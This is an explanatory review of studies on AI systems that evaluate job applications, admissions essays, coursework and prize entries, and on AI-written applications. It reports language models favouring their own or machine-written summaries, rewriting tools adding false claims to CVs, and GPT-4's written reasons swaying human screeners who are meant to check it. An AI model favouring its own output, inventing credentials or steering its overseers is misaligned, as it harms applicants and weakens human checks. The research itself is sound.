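Job interviews offer a cleaner test of confident framing, with a known direction. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025) prepared two answers to each of 100 interview questions. Both answers had the same content, but one included phrases such as "I think" and "it seems". Seven models scored simulated ten-answer interviews on a five-point scale, then decided whether each candidate should advance.

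All seven gave hedged answers lower scores. Hedged answers averaged 2.61 and confident ones 3.28, a difference of about 20 per cent. (The paper's abstract gives 25.6 per cent, which is roughly the gap as a share of the lower score.) Candidates who hedged were also less likely to advance without reservations.

A gap of two-thirds of a point is large on a five-point scale, but an interviewer who hears "I think you would use a hash table" might reasonably wonder whether the candidate knows. The researchers tried to place hedges where they would sound like a manner of speaking, and checked by hand that the meaning had survived. Even so, the models were at least partly penalising something an employer could care about. The models also seem to have misjudged the content. Their evaluations cited a lack of detail in 60 of 66 hedged interviews and 53 of 66 confident ones, though the answers contained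 the same information.

The researchers chose hedging partly because women do it slightly more than men in job interviews. In one study they cite, women used 22.1 hedges per thousand words and men used 20.3. The two sets of answers in the experiment differed by much more than this, so the penalty for an average woman would be a small fraction of 20 per cent.

### Model-written summaries against human ones

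The largest effects in the hiring literature come from work on self-preference. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) used 2,245 résumés that job seekers had written before language models were widely used. They removed the summary, typically about 50 words, from the top of each résumé and had nine models write new ones from the rest of the document. Each model then had to choose the stronger of its own summary and the human one, without the option of a tie and without seeing the rest of the résumé.

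A model might choose its own summary because it is better written, so the researchers controlled for quality in two ways. They used a regression to adjust for length, tone, grammar and similarity to the rest of the résumé. They also hired 18 people to each judge 30 pairs of summaries without knowing who had written them.

After the regression adjustment, six of the nine models had a bias of 67 to 82 per cent in favour of their own summaries. Bias here is the difference between two selection rates, so GPT-4o's 82 per cent means that it would choose its own summary about 91 per cent of the time and the human one 9 per cent. The three smallest models had much less bias, and the smallest had none. The human judges assessed summaries from three of the large models, and each of those models consistently chose its own summary even when the judges preferred the human one.

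But the two summaries often contained different facts. In one example from Xu and colleagues, the applicant's own summary describes a friendly attitude and an ability to solve network problems. GPT-4-turbo's version includes a degree from Ohio State University, fluency in English and Twi, and top customer satisfaction ratings. These facts came from elsewhere in the résumé, so the model's summary was honest. But an evaluator that sees only the summaries gets more checkable facts from the second one, and should prefer it. Adjusting for overall similarity to the résumé is unlikely to remove this advantage completely.

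The researchers ran a second version of the experiment that avoids most of this problem. They asked each model to revise the human-written summary, keeping every claim and adding no skills or achievements. Their regression coefficients imply that the same six models then had a bias of between 47 and 69 per cent.

| Evaluator | New summary | Revised human summary | New summary, told to ignore authorship | New summary, vote with two small models |
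| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 82 | 49 | 61 | 30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79 | 69 | 30 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 64 | 60 | 29 |

(Bias towards the model's own summary over the human one, in percentage points, after adjusting for quality. The figures for revised summaries are calculated from coefficients in Xu and colleagues.)

This is the better estimate of the effect of wording alone, and it is still large. Xu and colleagues report no automatic fact check like Chen and Xiao's, so the revisions may have added some claims. In the examples they print, the large models' revisions add little that a recruiter could check but make the tone firmer. For example, one revision changes "an emphasis in" personnel management to specialising in it.

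Rewriting is often less careful outside controlled experiments. *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring* (2026) describes tools that present experience in one field as a credential in a neighbouring one. It also warns that an invented certificate can survive into the interview, where later questions are asked as if it were real. Personnel Today reported on a recruitment agency that had ChatGPT improve 100 real CVs for one of its own jobs. The agency counted an average of 14 false additions or embellishments per CV, and a screening tool based on ChatGPT then scored the new versions significantly higher. This was a company's own test and not a careful study, but it shows why a higher score after rewriting is weak evidence that an evaluator prefers a certain style, since the evaluator may have accepted the new claims as true.

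### Is it really self-preference?

Xu and colleagues also had three models compare their own summaries with each other's, and the models did not consistently favour their own. After adjustment, DeepSeek-V3 still favoured its own work, by 12 points against GPT-4o and 15.5 against Llama 3.3 70B. Llama showed little preference, and GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own. When the researchers used human judgments to control for quality, none of the three had a statistically significant bias towards itself.

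So most of the 67 to 82 per cent probably reflects a preference for model-written summaries in general, with a smaller and less consistent preference for the evaluator's own. Xu and colleagues didn't have GPT-4o compare DeepSeek's summaries with the human ones, which would directly test whether it favours DeepSeek's as strongly as its own. If evaluators favour any competent model's prose, applicants can use whichever tool is at hand, but if they favour only their own, applicants have to guess which model the employer uses.

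To see how the bias might affect a shortlist, the researchers simulated hiring in 24 occupations. In each run, a model received two summaries for each of five candidates, one human-written and one model-written, and picked four of the ten. Averaged over three evaluators, the model-written summaries were between 23 and 60 per cent more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation. The gap was widest in business jobs such as sales and accounting, and narrowest in agriculture and car-related work.

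It isn't clear how to convert these percentages into places. If 60 per cent is a ratio, the model-written versions took about 2.5 of the four places on average. If it is a gap between selection rates, which is what "more likely" means elsewhere in the paper, they took about 3.5. Either way, the simulation is more realistic than the paired test in one respect, because its candidates differ. An evaluator that judged only qualifications could have picked both versions of the two best candidates, which would have split the places evenly. But the simulation used the newly written summaries, so the evaluator again had more facts about some candidates than about others.

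### What the two remedies do

The simpler remedy was to instruct the model not to consider whether a person or an AI had written the résumé. This cut Llama 3.3 70B's bias from 79 to 30, but DeepSeek-V3's only from 72 to 60. An employer would have to test the instruction on the model it uses.

The other remedy was a majority vote among the evaluator and two small models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, that had little or no self-preference. This reduced the bias of all three evaluators to 30 or less. Xu and colleagues call it highly effective, but the two small models outvote the large one whenever they agree, and they may not be any good at judging résumés. In Chen and Xiao's test, the 3-billion-parameter model identified the stronger candidate only 55 per cent of the time.

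If the employer replaced the small models with two coin tosses, the coins would agree half the time and decide the outcome at random. GPT-4o's choice would decide the rest. The bias would fall from GPT-4o's 82 to 41 without any improvement in judgment. The real panel's bias was 30, so added noise could explain much of the reduction. Xu and colleagues didn't measure whether the panel still picked better-qualified candidates, which an employer would need to know before using it.

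### Newer models and the size of the effect

The models in that study date from 2024 or earlier. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, tested more recent ones, including Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 500 candidates, 50 for each of ten jobs. Half the candidates for each job were a strong match and half a moderate one. Nine of the eleven models then scored the CV alone, the letter alone, and both together, on a scale from 1 to 10.

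This design measures the effects of writing and qualifications on the same scale. When evaluators saw only the CV, strong matches scored an average of 2.25 points higher than moderate ones. When they saw only the letter, candidates scored 0.45 points higher with the most popular writer, Gemini 3.5 Flash, than with the average writer, and 0.53 points lower with a small Llama model that runs on a laptop. When evaluators saw both the letter and the CV, the most popular writer's advantage shrank to 0.12 points, about a twentieth of the gap between strong and moderate candidates.

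Some models still favored their own letters when the CV was present. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored its own letters 0.22 points above its average for all writers, GPT-5-mini 0.19 and Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.14. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no such preference. Pagan and colleagues trace most of these preferences to measurable features such as readability and how closely a letter matches the advertisement. A close match is partly substantive, since a letter can achieve it by picking the candidate's most relevant experience.

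These small effects are compatible with a bias of 82 per cent. When a model must choose between two descriptions of the same person, only the wording differs, so even a slight preference can settle almost every case. The 82 per cent shows how consistently GPT-4o leaned one way, but not how many points the preference was worth or how large a difference in qualifications would have overridden it. Scores can show both, and in Pagan and colleagues' study both were small.

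The choice of writing tool still had some effect. Pagan and colleagues gave strong candidates letters from one model and moderate candidates letters from another, and counted how often a moderate candidate came out ahead. In the worst combination, about two of every 25 strong candidates lost their place because of the tool used. The effect would presumably be larger among candidates closer in quality and for employers who read only cover letters.

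Models wrote all the letters, so this study can't show whether newer evaluators still prefer machine prose to human prose. Earlier results were strong for that comparison but weak and mixed for the comparison between models, which is the only one this study repeats.

*LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) reports tests with résumés that were identical except for the candidate's attitude to AI. Models tended to mark down candidates who expressed scepticism about AI, but in more realistic comparisons this effect was limited relative to differences in qualifications.

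### Two commercial platforms

Employers often buy a finished hiring product and do not choose the model or write its instructions. The campaign group Privacy International tested two such products, Manatal and Talenteria, in January and February 2026, and published the results in July as *Humanless Resources?*. Two staff members applied for jobs the group had previously advertised, one as a legal officer and the other as a technologist. Each applied to ten identical listings with a CV they had written, then again with one from ChatGPT.

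The ChatGPT CVs scored higher on both platforms. For the technologist role, Talenteria gave the human CV between 1.9 and 3.3 out of 10 and the ChatGPT CV between 4.4 and 4.57. For the legal officer role, it gave the human CV between 5.5 and 7.23 and the ChatGPT CV about 8.7 to 9.2, inferred from the published gaps between the scores. Manatal usually gave the technologist's own CV a 28 per cent match with the job, but gave the ChatGPT version as high as 78 per cent.

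The ChatGPT CVs earned these scores even though they were obviously incomplete. The technologist's CV had a placeholder in square brackets where the degree and university should have been, and the legal officer's listed several possible degree subjects for the applicant to choose from. Neither included the employers or universities named in the human versions, so a recruiter would have had fewer facts to check in the higher-scoring CV.

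This is the most striking hiring result, but it doesn't isolate AI-written style. Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026) describes the human CVs as "bare-bones" lists of education and work experience. ChatGPT received the applicant's name, their previous jobs and the entire job listing, with an instruction to create a CV from the information in the listing. Anything in its CVs beyond the name and previous jobs must have come from the listing or the model. The ChatGPT CVs therefore differed from the human ones in authorship, in how closely they matched the listing, and probably in what they claimed the applicant could do.

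Talenteria (2026) replied that its system does not deliberately favour AI writing, and that a CV tailored to a job description may score higher because it contains more matching terms. Privacy International also suspected keyword matching. Webster's results make this explanation plausible, but it is a weak defence, because a platform that gives about 9 out of 10 to a CV with no degree subject is rewarding the applicant for repeating the advertisement. Testing a third CV, tailored by hand to the same listing, would have shown how much of the gap came from the AI writing.

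Talenteria says it used a GPT-4-generation model at the time and has since moved to the GPT-5 family. It also says it now extracts more specific criteria from each job description and lets recruiters override the score. Manatal did not reply.

The platforms also scored the same CV inconsistently. The legal officer's own CV varied by 1.73 points on Talenteria across ten identical listings. Privacy International later set an automatic rejection threshold of 6, which falls inside that range, so the same CV could pass or fail by chance.

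## University admissions: AI readers and AI-written essays

A reader can check less of an admissions essay than of a résumé. The essay might describe a parent's illness or a wish to work in public service, and the evaluator usually has only the applicant's word for it. Many universities also read essays partly to judge how well applicants write. Bloomberg Government's *Colleges Are Letting AI Bots Help Make Decisions on Who to Admit* (2026) describes admissions departments across the United States turning to AI to read essays and review transcripts. Virginia Tech and the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill (UNC) are two of the better-documented cases.

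### Virginia Tech's AI reader

Virginia Tech received 57,622 first-year applications for autumn 2025, a record, for about 7,000 places. Each applicant writes four short essays. Two people used to score every essay on a 12-point scale, and a third read it if their scores differed by more than four points. Virginia Tech's *FAQs* set out the process that replaced this in the 2025–26 cycle:

1. One member of the admissions team scores the essay.
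2. A language model also scores it.
3. If the two scores differ by more than two points, a second person reads the essay.
4. Admissions staff make the final decision on the applicant.

The university says the model only confirms the human reader's score. *After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it* (Gecker, 2025) reports that the university trained the model on past applicants' essays and the scoring rubric. The model can read about 250,000 essays in under an hour, while a person takes about two minutes per essay. Juan Espinoza, the vice provost for enrollment management, told Gecker that this saves at least 8,000 hours. At two minutes per essay, reading every essay from 57,622 applicants once would take about 7,700 hours, so the estimate seems to leave out the extra readings required when the two scores disagree.

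The two-point threshold is tighter than the old one, but how much it catches depends on how much the model's scores vary. A model that gave every essay a 7 would confirm any human score from 5 to 9. The rule also misses mistakes that both readers make. If the person and the model both give a fluent but empty essay a similarly high score, the process doesn't flag it for another reader.

Virginia Tech says its researchers tested the model for accuracy and fairness, but its announcement includes no figures. In October 2026 it reported that the first class admitted under the new system had 7,495 students, from 58,052 applications. It doesn't appear to have published how often the human and AI readers disagreed, or which of them the second person tended to support.

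Louis Hickman, the psychologist who leads the university's research team, co-wrote an earlier study behind the project, *Using artificial intelligence to assess personal qualities in college admissions* (2023). Research assistants and admissions officers read 3,131 essays about activities and jobs, and noted which of seven personal qualities each one showed. Language models trained on these judgments could reproduce them across demographic groups. The researchers then scored the essays of 309,594 applicants, and the scores improved predictions of who would graduate within six years.

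This is better evidence than agreement with human readers, because graduation is an outcome separate from the essay. But the models differ from the one Virginia Tech now uses, and the applicants must have written their essays years before ChatGPT existed. An essay about perseverance may have been a better sign of perseverance when applicants had to write it themselves.

### UNC's score for writing quality

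UNC has used Project Essay Grade, a program from Measurement Incorporated, since 2019. The Daily Tar Heel's *Documents reveal UNC admissions has used AI to review grammar and writing* (2025) reports that the program scores application essays from 1 to 4. The program predates modern language models. It measures features of an essay and predicts the score a human grader would give, according to a company paper quoted in The Daily Tar Heel's *UNC confirms admissions essays are reviewed by Durham-based company's technology* (2025). According to UNC's guidelines for readers, the score reflects factors including word choice, sentence structure, grammar, punctuation and length.

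UNC chose the program because it could score the mechanics of writing and leave the content to staff, who read every essay and can override the score. This division of labour is sensible, as long as staff remember that the score measures only mechanics.

The score seems to have mattered most in close decisions. The Daily Tar Heel's *UNC uses AI in admissions review process, documents show how* (2025) describes presentations from January 2023, when the admissions office had to change provisional decisions to meet its targets: it needed to move 700 North Carolina residents out of the admitted group and 450 from the waiting list to rejection, and to admit 175 more applicants from abroad. In the presentations, readers were told to pay attention to the automated essay scores, along with extracurricular activities and personal qualities. Rachelle Feldman, the vice provost for enrollment, told the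 newspaper that she doubted the score alone would ever decide a case.

Feldman also said that the program generally scores essays more consistently than human graders do, though The Daily Tar Heel reports no figures. Consistent scores can still be inaccurate measures of an applicant's own ability, particularly now that applicants can use a chatbot to correct their grammar.

UNC has since dropped its two short-answer questions for the 2026–27 cycle, according to College Transitions' *2026-27 UNC Chapel Hill Supplemental Essays* (2026), and now requires only the Common Application essay, which applicants send to many universities. Some universities restrict AI more tightly. The University of Washington Graduate School's *AI Usage in Graduate Admissions* (2026) bars AI tools from making subjective judgments about applicants, ranking them or eliminating them.

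### Sorting 1,200 statements at Purdue

Purdue University gave a language model a larger role in choosing undergraduates for its summer research programme (Aggarwal, Kobak and Howarter, 2026, *Using Large Language Models to Support High-Volume Application Review*). Fixed rules, such as a minimum grade average and a statement of at least 450 words, cut about 3,000 applications to about 1,200. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored each remaining applicant's statement of purpose from 0 to 3 on six criteria, including initiative, problem solving and career direction. For each score, it had to list positive and negative points and support them with excerpts from the statement.

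The staff rewrote their rubric after seeing how the model used it. The old version included phrases such as "contagious enthusiasm", while the new one covers specific behaviour, such as whether the applicant has applied for competitive opportunities. Aggarwal and colleagues found that this made the scores more consistent and easier to check. The change also directs the model away from tone and towards facts. But an excerpt from an essay doesn't prove that what the applicant wrote is true, and some criteria are easy to meet with a chatbot's help, such as mentioning particular departments or faculty at Purdue.

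The scoring took 4.6 hours and cost $25. The programme coordinator then went through the applicants in order of total score and drew up a shortlist in about four hours. That averages about 12 seconds for each of the 1,200 statements, which ran from 500 to 2,000 words. The coordinator could check the excerpts in that time but could not read the statements, and applicants near the bottom of the list probably got less attention than average. Aggarwal and colleagues call this human review essential and stress that the model did not choose the shortlist, but the model's ranking must have strongly influenced who received serious consideration.

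The scores were also less dependable for low-scoring statements. When GPT-5.2 gave a statement at least 13 points out of 18, two other OpenAI models usually scored it similarly, with an average spread of about 2 points. For statements it scored below 10, the average spread was 4 points or more. Some of the wider spread arose because the older GPT-4o tended to be more lenient with weak statements.

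Aggarwal and colleagues did not formally compare the model's scores with human ones. They adjusted the instructions until the model matched the coordinator's scores on about nine example statements, which is little evidence of how well it scored the rest.

### What ChatGPT did to the essays

The most detailed evidence on AI-written essays comes from *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026). The study covers 7,462 applications to a competitive American master's programme in public policy, submitted between 2020 and 2025. Each applicant wrote five essays, and from 2023 applicants had to sign a statement that they had not used generative AI.

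GPTZero, a commercial AI detector, flagged at least one essay as mainly AI-written in 22 per cent of applications in 2023, 45 per cent in 2024 and 56 per cent in 2025. It flagged about 1 per cent in the three years before ChatGPT, so false alarms can explain very little of the rise. The 2025 rate was 69 per cent among international applicants and 39 per cent among domestic ones. GPTZero flagged a smaller share of individual essays, 29 per cent in 2025, because many applicants used AI for only some of their five essays. Isley and colleagues also cite *The Digital Divide in Generative AI* (Lee, Borchers and colleagues, 2026), which had estimated that 8 to 10 per cent of the text in essays sent to one engineering school looked AI-generated in the year after ChatGPT's release.

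To measure essay quality, Isley and colleagues had GPT-5-mini grade the essays from 1 to 5 on seven dimensions. For grammar, an essay with no more than one surface error received 5, and one with 11 or more received 1. Five of the programme's admissions officers also rated up to 100 essays each on a six-point scale. GPTZero had classed half of these essays as human-written and half as AI-written. The researchers used a regression to find the weights on the seven grades that best predicted the officers' ratings.

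| Dimension | Effect of one extra point on the officers' rating | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Responding to the prompt | 0.48 | 0.01 to 0.94 |
| Voice | 0.23 | 0.11 to 0.35 |
| Commitment to public service | 0.21 | 0.06 to 0.37 |
| Grammar | 0.21 | 0.06 to 0.35 |
| Style | 0.21 | 0.02 to 0.39 |
| Clarity | 0.11 | -0.13 to 0.34 |
| Leadership | 0.06 | -0.07 to 0.20 |

The weighted score correlated at 0.70 with the officers' average ratings. This figure is probably slightly too high, because the researchers calculated it on the same essays they had used to set the weights.

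The weights also roughly show what the officers valued. Isley and colleagues call grammar, style and clarity mechanical, and the other four dimensions substantive. One extra point on every mechanical dimension raises the predicted rating by 0.52, and one extra point on every substantive dimension raises it by 0.98. But voice, one of the substantive dimensions, is closer to presentation than to anything a reader could verify. Moving it to the mechanical group makes the two totals almost equal, at 0.75 and 0.76. This comparison is loose, because the intervals are wide and a point for grammar is not the same size as a point for leadership. Still, a model trained to imitate these officers would give presentation considerable weight.

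After ChatGPT's release, the mechanical scores rose sharply, while the substantive scores rose much less. By 2025, mechanical scores had improved about twice as much among international applicants as among domestic ones, after adjusting for the rest of their applications. The scores for leadership, public service and responding to the prompt had started rising before ChatGPT, so AI may not explain even their modest improvement. A program like UNC's, which scores only mechanics, would have recorded a large improvement in writing even though applicants had become only slightly better at answering the question.

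### The penalty for AI-written essays

Better writing did not give AI users an overall advantage. In 2023 and 2024, an applicant's chance of admission was 7.7 percentage points lower for each AI-written essay, but much of this difference came from other parts of their applications. Isley and colleagues therefore used double machine learning. They predicted both AI use and admission from about 400 measures of the rest of the application, including grades, test scores and recommendation letters. They then checked whether applicants who used more AI than predicted were also admitted less often than predicted.

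With these adjustments, each AI-written essay reduced the chance of admission by 1.5 percentage points. Applicants who used AI submitted 2.32 such essays on average, so the typical user lost about 3.5 points. AI-written essays were generally better, which hid part of the penalty. Adjusting for essay quality as well raised the estimate to 2.6 points per essay, or about 6 points for the typical user. A second detector, Pangram, gave similar estimates of 1.6 points per essay before the quality adjustment and 2.2 after it.

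The researchers had the same materials as the admissions officers, which limits how much they could have missed. But they reduced those materials to numerical measures, which might leave out something an officer would notice. For example, AI-written essays might contain more generic ideas, and an officer could mark them down for that without suspecting AI. The larger estimate may also be biased because it adjusts for essay quality, which AI use itself changes.

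The admissions office did not use AI detectors, so any deliberate penalty must have come from readers who recognised AI writing themselves. The five officers who rated essays also guessed whether AI had written each one. Given one AI-written and one human essay, they would rate the AI-written one as more likely to be AI about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. One officer gave the same answer about authorship for nearly every essay.

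Officers would be wrong more often in real admissions, because half the essays in the experiment were AI-written, compared with 22 per cent of those submitted in 2024. The published figures imply that officers suspected AI in about 72 per cent of AI-written essays and 33 per cent of human ones. If they judged essays the same way in the 2024 cycle, roughly six in ten of the essays they suspected would be ones that GPTZero did not class as AI-written. Officers may suspect AI less often when nobody has asked them to look for it, which would reduce the number of mistakes.

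These mistakes matter because the lower ratings were linked to suspicion rather than authorship. Isley and colleagues compared essays with the same model quality score and adjusted for whether AI had written them. Each step up the six-point suspicion scale was associated with a rating about 0.12 points lower, or 0.6 points across the full scale. Actual AI authorship made almost no difference after adjusting for suspicion.

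So an applicant who wrote every word could be penalized while one who used AI was not. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks because the officers judged quality and authorship at the same time, and some may have disliked an essay first and then decided that AI wrote it.

### If the model replaced the admissions officers

GPT-5-mini also gave low scores to the essays that officers considered very likely to be AI-written, but the officers rated them even lower. Only 22 of the 460 ratings fall into this category, so the size of the gap is uncertain. If the programme used the model's score instead of its officers' ratings, applicants who used AI would probably be penalised less for seeming to use it and would still gain from better writing.

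The penalty for an AI-written essay was 2.6 points compared with an equally good human one, but only 1.5 points overall, so better writing seems to have offset about 1.1 points. By this rough estimate, an evaluator that rewarded the better writing without penalizing AI use would raise the typical AI user's chance of admission by about 2.5 points instead of lowering it by 3.5. The true figures could be quite different, because each penalty estimate has a standard error of 0.6 points and Isley and colleagues did not test such an evaluator. The gain would also shrink as more applicants used AI, because the number of places would stay the same.

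There is no sign in the data that GPT-5-mini favoured AI-written essays for their own sake, as several models did with AI-written résumé summaries. If it had overrated these essays, officers who did not suspect AI should have rated them lower than human essays with the same model score. Instead, these officers rated the AI-written and human essays about the same, with a margin of error of about 0.2 points on the six-point scale. This is reassuring, but GPT-5-mini graded each essay on separate criteria, whereas the résumé studies found the strongest preferences when models chose between two texts.

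A programme that forbids AI would therefore start rewarding people who broke its rule. Relying on officers' suspicions would be a poor alternative because they often suspect the wrong people. The programme could instead give less weight to grammar and style, which would remove much of the advantage without anyone having to guess who used AI. That would make sense if it mainly wants to assess commitment to public service, but it would lose useful information if it wants to assess writing ability. After seeing early results from the study, the programme overhauled its admissions process for the 2025 cycle.

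### What coursework marking adds

A correlation of 0.70 is well within the range other studies report for essays. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, reviewed 65 studies and found correlations from 0.05 to 0.91, with many between 0.50 and 0.80. Kappa values, which correct for chance agreement, ranged from 0.00 to 0.97. Fifty-five of the studies used language-learning tasks, where examiners often want to measure writing quality, so agreement on those tasks is weak evidence that a model can judge an essay's content.

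Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, looked at writing where the content matters more. They had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments from the University of Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan University and the University of Nottingham. They tried 27 versions of the instructions on a fifth of the assignments, chose the best version for each model, and tested it on the rest.

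The best model's rank correlation with the human marks was 0.67 at Cambridge, 0.46 at Nottingham and 0.43 at Manchester Metropolitan. Older studies of human markers on comparable work found correlations between 0.47 and 0.93. The best model therefore agreed with the human marks about as well as a second human marker would at Cambridge, and its correlations at the other two universities were slightly below the lowest human figure.

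All three models also squeezed their marks towards the middle. On average, they gave 11.6 points too many to work that human markers had given less than 50 out of 100, and 11.9 too few to first-class work (70 or above). Even a perfect marker would show some of this pattern, because some of the lowest human marks were too harsh and some of the highest too generous. But this can't explain all of it. A ten-point difference between two human marks shrank to about 2.7 points in the models' combined marks, whereas a perfect marker would keep about 4.7 points even if human marking were as unreliable as the lowest of those correlations suggests.

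Overvaluing weak work is a serious problem when a university decides who passes. It matters less in admissions, where the ranking of applicants counts for more than their exact marks, so the more relevant question is what determines the ranking.

Corsi and colleagues measured 33 features of each assignment, including vocabulary, sentence structure, readability and length. They combined these into six components and tested how well the components predicted the marks.

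| | Human marks | Combined machine marks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variation explained by all six components and the institution | 11.1% | 38.5% |
| Marks gained per unit of length and information density | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Marks gained per unit of vocabulary richness | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Marks gained per unit of sentence complexity and readability | 0.01 | 0.34 |

The first row shows that the writing predicted machine marks much better than human marks. Combining three models exaggerates the difference by averaging out their individual quirks, but the figure for each model alone was between 32 and 37 per cent. Inconsistent human marking also exaggerates the difference, because no feature of the text can predict a marker's random error. Correcting for the lowest of the human correlations would raise the human figure from 11 to about 24 per cent, still below the figure for any of the models.

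For most of these features, though, the models did not give many more extra marks than people did. They gave slightly fewer for length and slightly more for vocabulary. The clearest exception is sentence complexity, for which the models gave extra marks and people apparently gave none, but the human estimate is imprecise enough that the true figure could be about as high as the models'. The features predict the models' marks better mainly because other things, presumably including the quality of the psychology, affected those marks less than they affected the human marks.

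The study is also correlational. Students who write longer, richer sentences may know more psychology, and Corsi and colleagues did not rewrite any assignments to separate the effect of wording from that of knowledge. Their results fit the idea that machine rankings depend more on presentation than human rankings do, but do not prove that better wording alone would raise a mark.

Using several models did not solve the problem. All three differed from the human mark in the same direction on 63 per cent of assignments, whereas Corsi and colleagues would expect 19 per cent if the models' errors were independent. The models may share a bias, or the human mark may sometimes have been wrong. The study can't distinguish these possibilities because each assignment had only one human mark. Telling the models to avoid bunching their marks did not make any of them more accurate. Giving them the university's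 full marking rubric did not either, and it made Gemini less accurate. The rubric result is a reason to be cautious about Purdue's informal finding that a more specific rubric helped, although Purdue's staff had rewritten theirs for the model.

The problem could be more or less serious in admissions than in coursework. A story about an applicant's childhood gives an evaluator less to check than a psychology assignment, which a marker can compare with what psychologists know. An AI evaluator might therefore rely even more on the writing. However, Virginia Tech trained its AI reader on its own past essays, so it might follow local standards more closely than the models Corsi and colleagues used, which were given no examples. Admissions officers also have grades and other evidence, so a mistake about one essay affects the decision less than a wrong mark affects a student's result.

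The models' accuracy differed among the three universities, so test results from one may not hold at another. The models' average error was 3.1 points larger at Manchester Metropolitan than at Cambridge, and only about an eighth of that gap came from the different mix of strong and weak work. An admissions office considering Virginia Tech's approach would need to test it on its own applicants' essays, even if Virginia Tech published excellent results.

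## Prizes and awards: AI screening and AI-written entries

Virginia Tech and Purdue both use AI evaluators but leave the final decision to people. This safeguard is useful only if those people can still disagree with the model after seeing its output. An experiment at an innovation prize tested this directly, but the evidence from prizes is thin. The experiment covered only 48 entries, an advertising award published few details of its own trial, and both used versions of GPT-4, a model from 2023.

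### The MIT Solve experiment

MIT Solve runs yearly competitions for social entrepreneurs. It received more than 2,200 applications in 2024, and its staff usually reject about half before outside judges see them. In *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2024), Lane, Boussioux and colleagues tested how GPT-4's advice affects this initial screening. They picked 48 entries at random from the 531 submitted to a competition on health equity.

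Screeners apply five criteria. Solve's staff consider three of them objective: whether the project has at least a prototype, addresses the competition's question, and relies on technology. They consider the other two subjective: whether the application is complete, appropriate and intelligible, and whether it is good enough to be worth an outside reviewer's time.

For each criterion, GPT-4 wrote about 200 words of reasons and gave a percentage chance that the entry passed. The researchers set the pass mark at 75 per cent because Solve wanted to screen out more than half of the entries. GPT-4 could therefore recommend failing an entry that it had given a 70 per cent chance of passing. It recommended failing 28 of the 48 entries.

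The screeners were 72 experts (Solve's staff, reviewers and other affiliates) and 156 community screeners, mostly business students. Each person worked in two of three conditions:

- no AI recommendation
- GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail the entry on each criterion
- the same recommendation with GPT-4's written reasons

In every condition, screeners could read the full application and an AI-written summary, with a timer set to two and a half minutes. Those who saw a recommendation failed entries 9 percentage points more often than those who did not.

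| GPT-4's recommendation | No AI | Recommendation only | Recommendation with reasons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pass | 22 | 12 | 12 |
| Fail on objective criteria | 59 | 82 | 79 |
| Fail on subjective criteria | 24 | 44 | 56 |
| All entries | 32 | 38 | 43 |

(Percentage of decisions to fail the entry, calculated from the pass rates and effects in Lane and colleagues.)

When GPT-4 recommended failing an entry on objective criteria, showing screeners its written reasons did not significantly change the share who followed the recommendation. On subjective criteria, showing the reasons raised that share by 12 percentage points. Three-quarters of unaided screeners passed these entries, but most of those who could read GPT-4's reasons failed them. Nearly two-thirds of this shift came from the recommendation alone, so hiding the reasons would remove only part of the model's influence.

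The published agreement rates imply that GPT-4 failed only about 12 entries on objective criteria and 16 on subjective ones, so a few unusual entries could have affected the contrast between the two.

Solve normally has two people screen each entry separately, then discuss it if they disagree. If every entry that GPT-4 failed on subjective criteria had the same average chance of being failed by a screener, and the two screeners decided independently, both would fail such an entry about 6 per cent of the time without AI, 19 per cent with the recommendation alone and 31 per cent with reasons. Real entries differ in quality, which would raise all three figures. But a second screener is less useful as a check when both have read the same argument for rejection.

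### Why the reasons had more effect on subjective criteria

A screener can check GPT-4's claim that a project has no prototype by looking in the application, but has little beyond a personal impression for checking its judgment that a project isn't good enough to deserve a reviewer's time. Human review is therefore a weaker safeguard on the criteria that are hardest to check. In this case the persuasive text came from GPT-4 rather than the applicant, and it influenced the screeners who were supposed to catch GPT-4's mistakes.

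Subjective criteria can include things that are checkable. Solve's staff, for example, put completeness under a subjective criterion, although a screener can check whether an application is complete.

Time pressure may have contributed. GPT-4's reasons on all five criteria came to about 1,000 words, which most people would need more than two and a half minutes to read. Screeners who had the reasons took no longer to decide than the others, so any time they spent on the reasons probably left them less time to read the application.

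Mouse-click data gives some support for the idea that checking helps. When GPT-4 failed an entry on objective criteria and gave reasons, screeners who clicked more were more likely to overrule it. Lane and colleagues think this may reflect greater scrutiny, but screeners who already disagreed with GPT-4 may have clicked more to find support for their view.

The experts were no better than the community screeners at resisting recommendations to fail an entry. But they counted as experts because of their connection to Solve, and many may have had no special knowledge of health care. Digital Health Insights reports a different result from a study of skin diagnosis. Trained clinicians, who knew enough to compare the AI explanations with what they saw, were much better than laypeople at resisting explanations that conflicted with their own judgment.

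### Whether the reasons led to better decisions

Solve wanted to fail at least half of the entries, and unaided screeners failed only 32 per cent, so more rejections aren't necessarily worse. Lane and colleagues therefore compared the screeners' choices with ratings from outside judges. By that measure, screeners who saw only the recommendations picked better entries than the other two groups.

Later versions of the paper describe this result differently. The conference version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), reports that both groups with AI did better than unaided screeners. It also warns that written reasons may lead screeners to reject more unconventional ideas with high potential. A newer version, which Wright (2026) describes in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, again finds an improvement only from recommendations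 without reasons. In that version, screeners who were given reasons rejected substantially more entries that an expert panel would have advanced.

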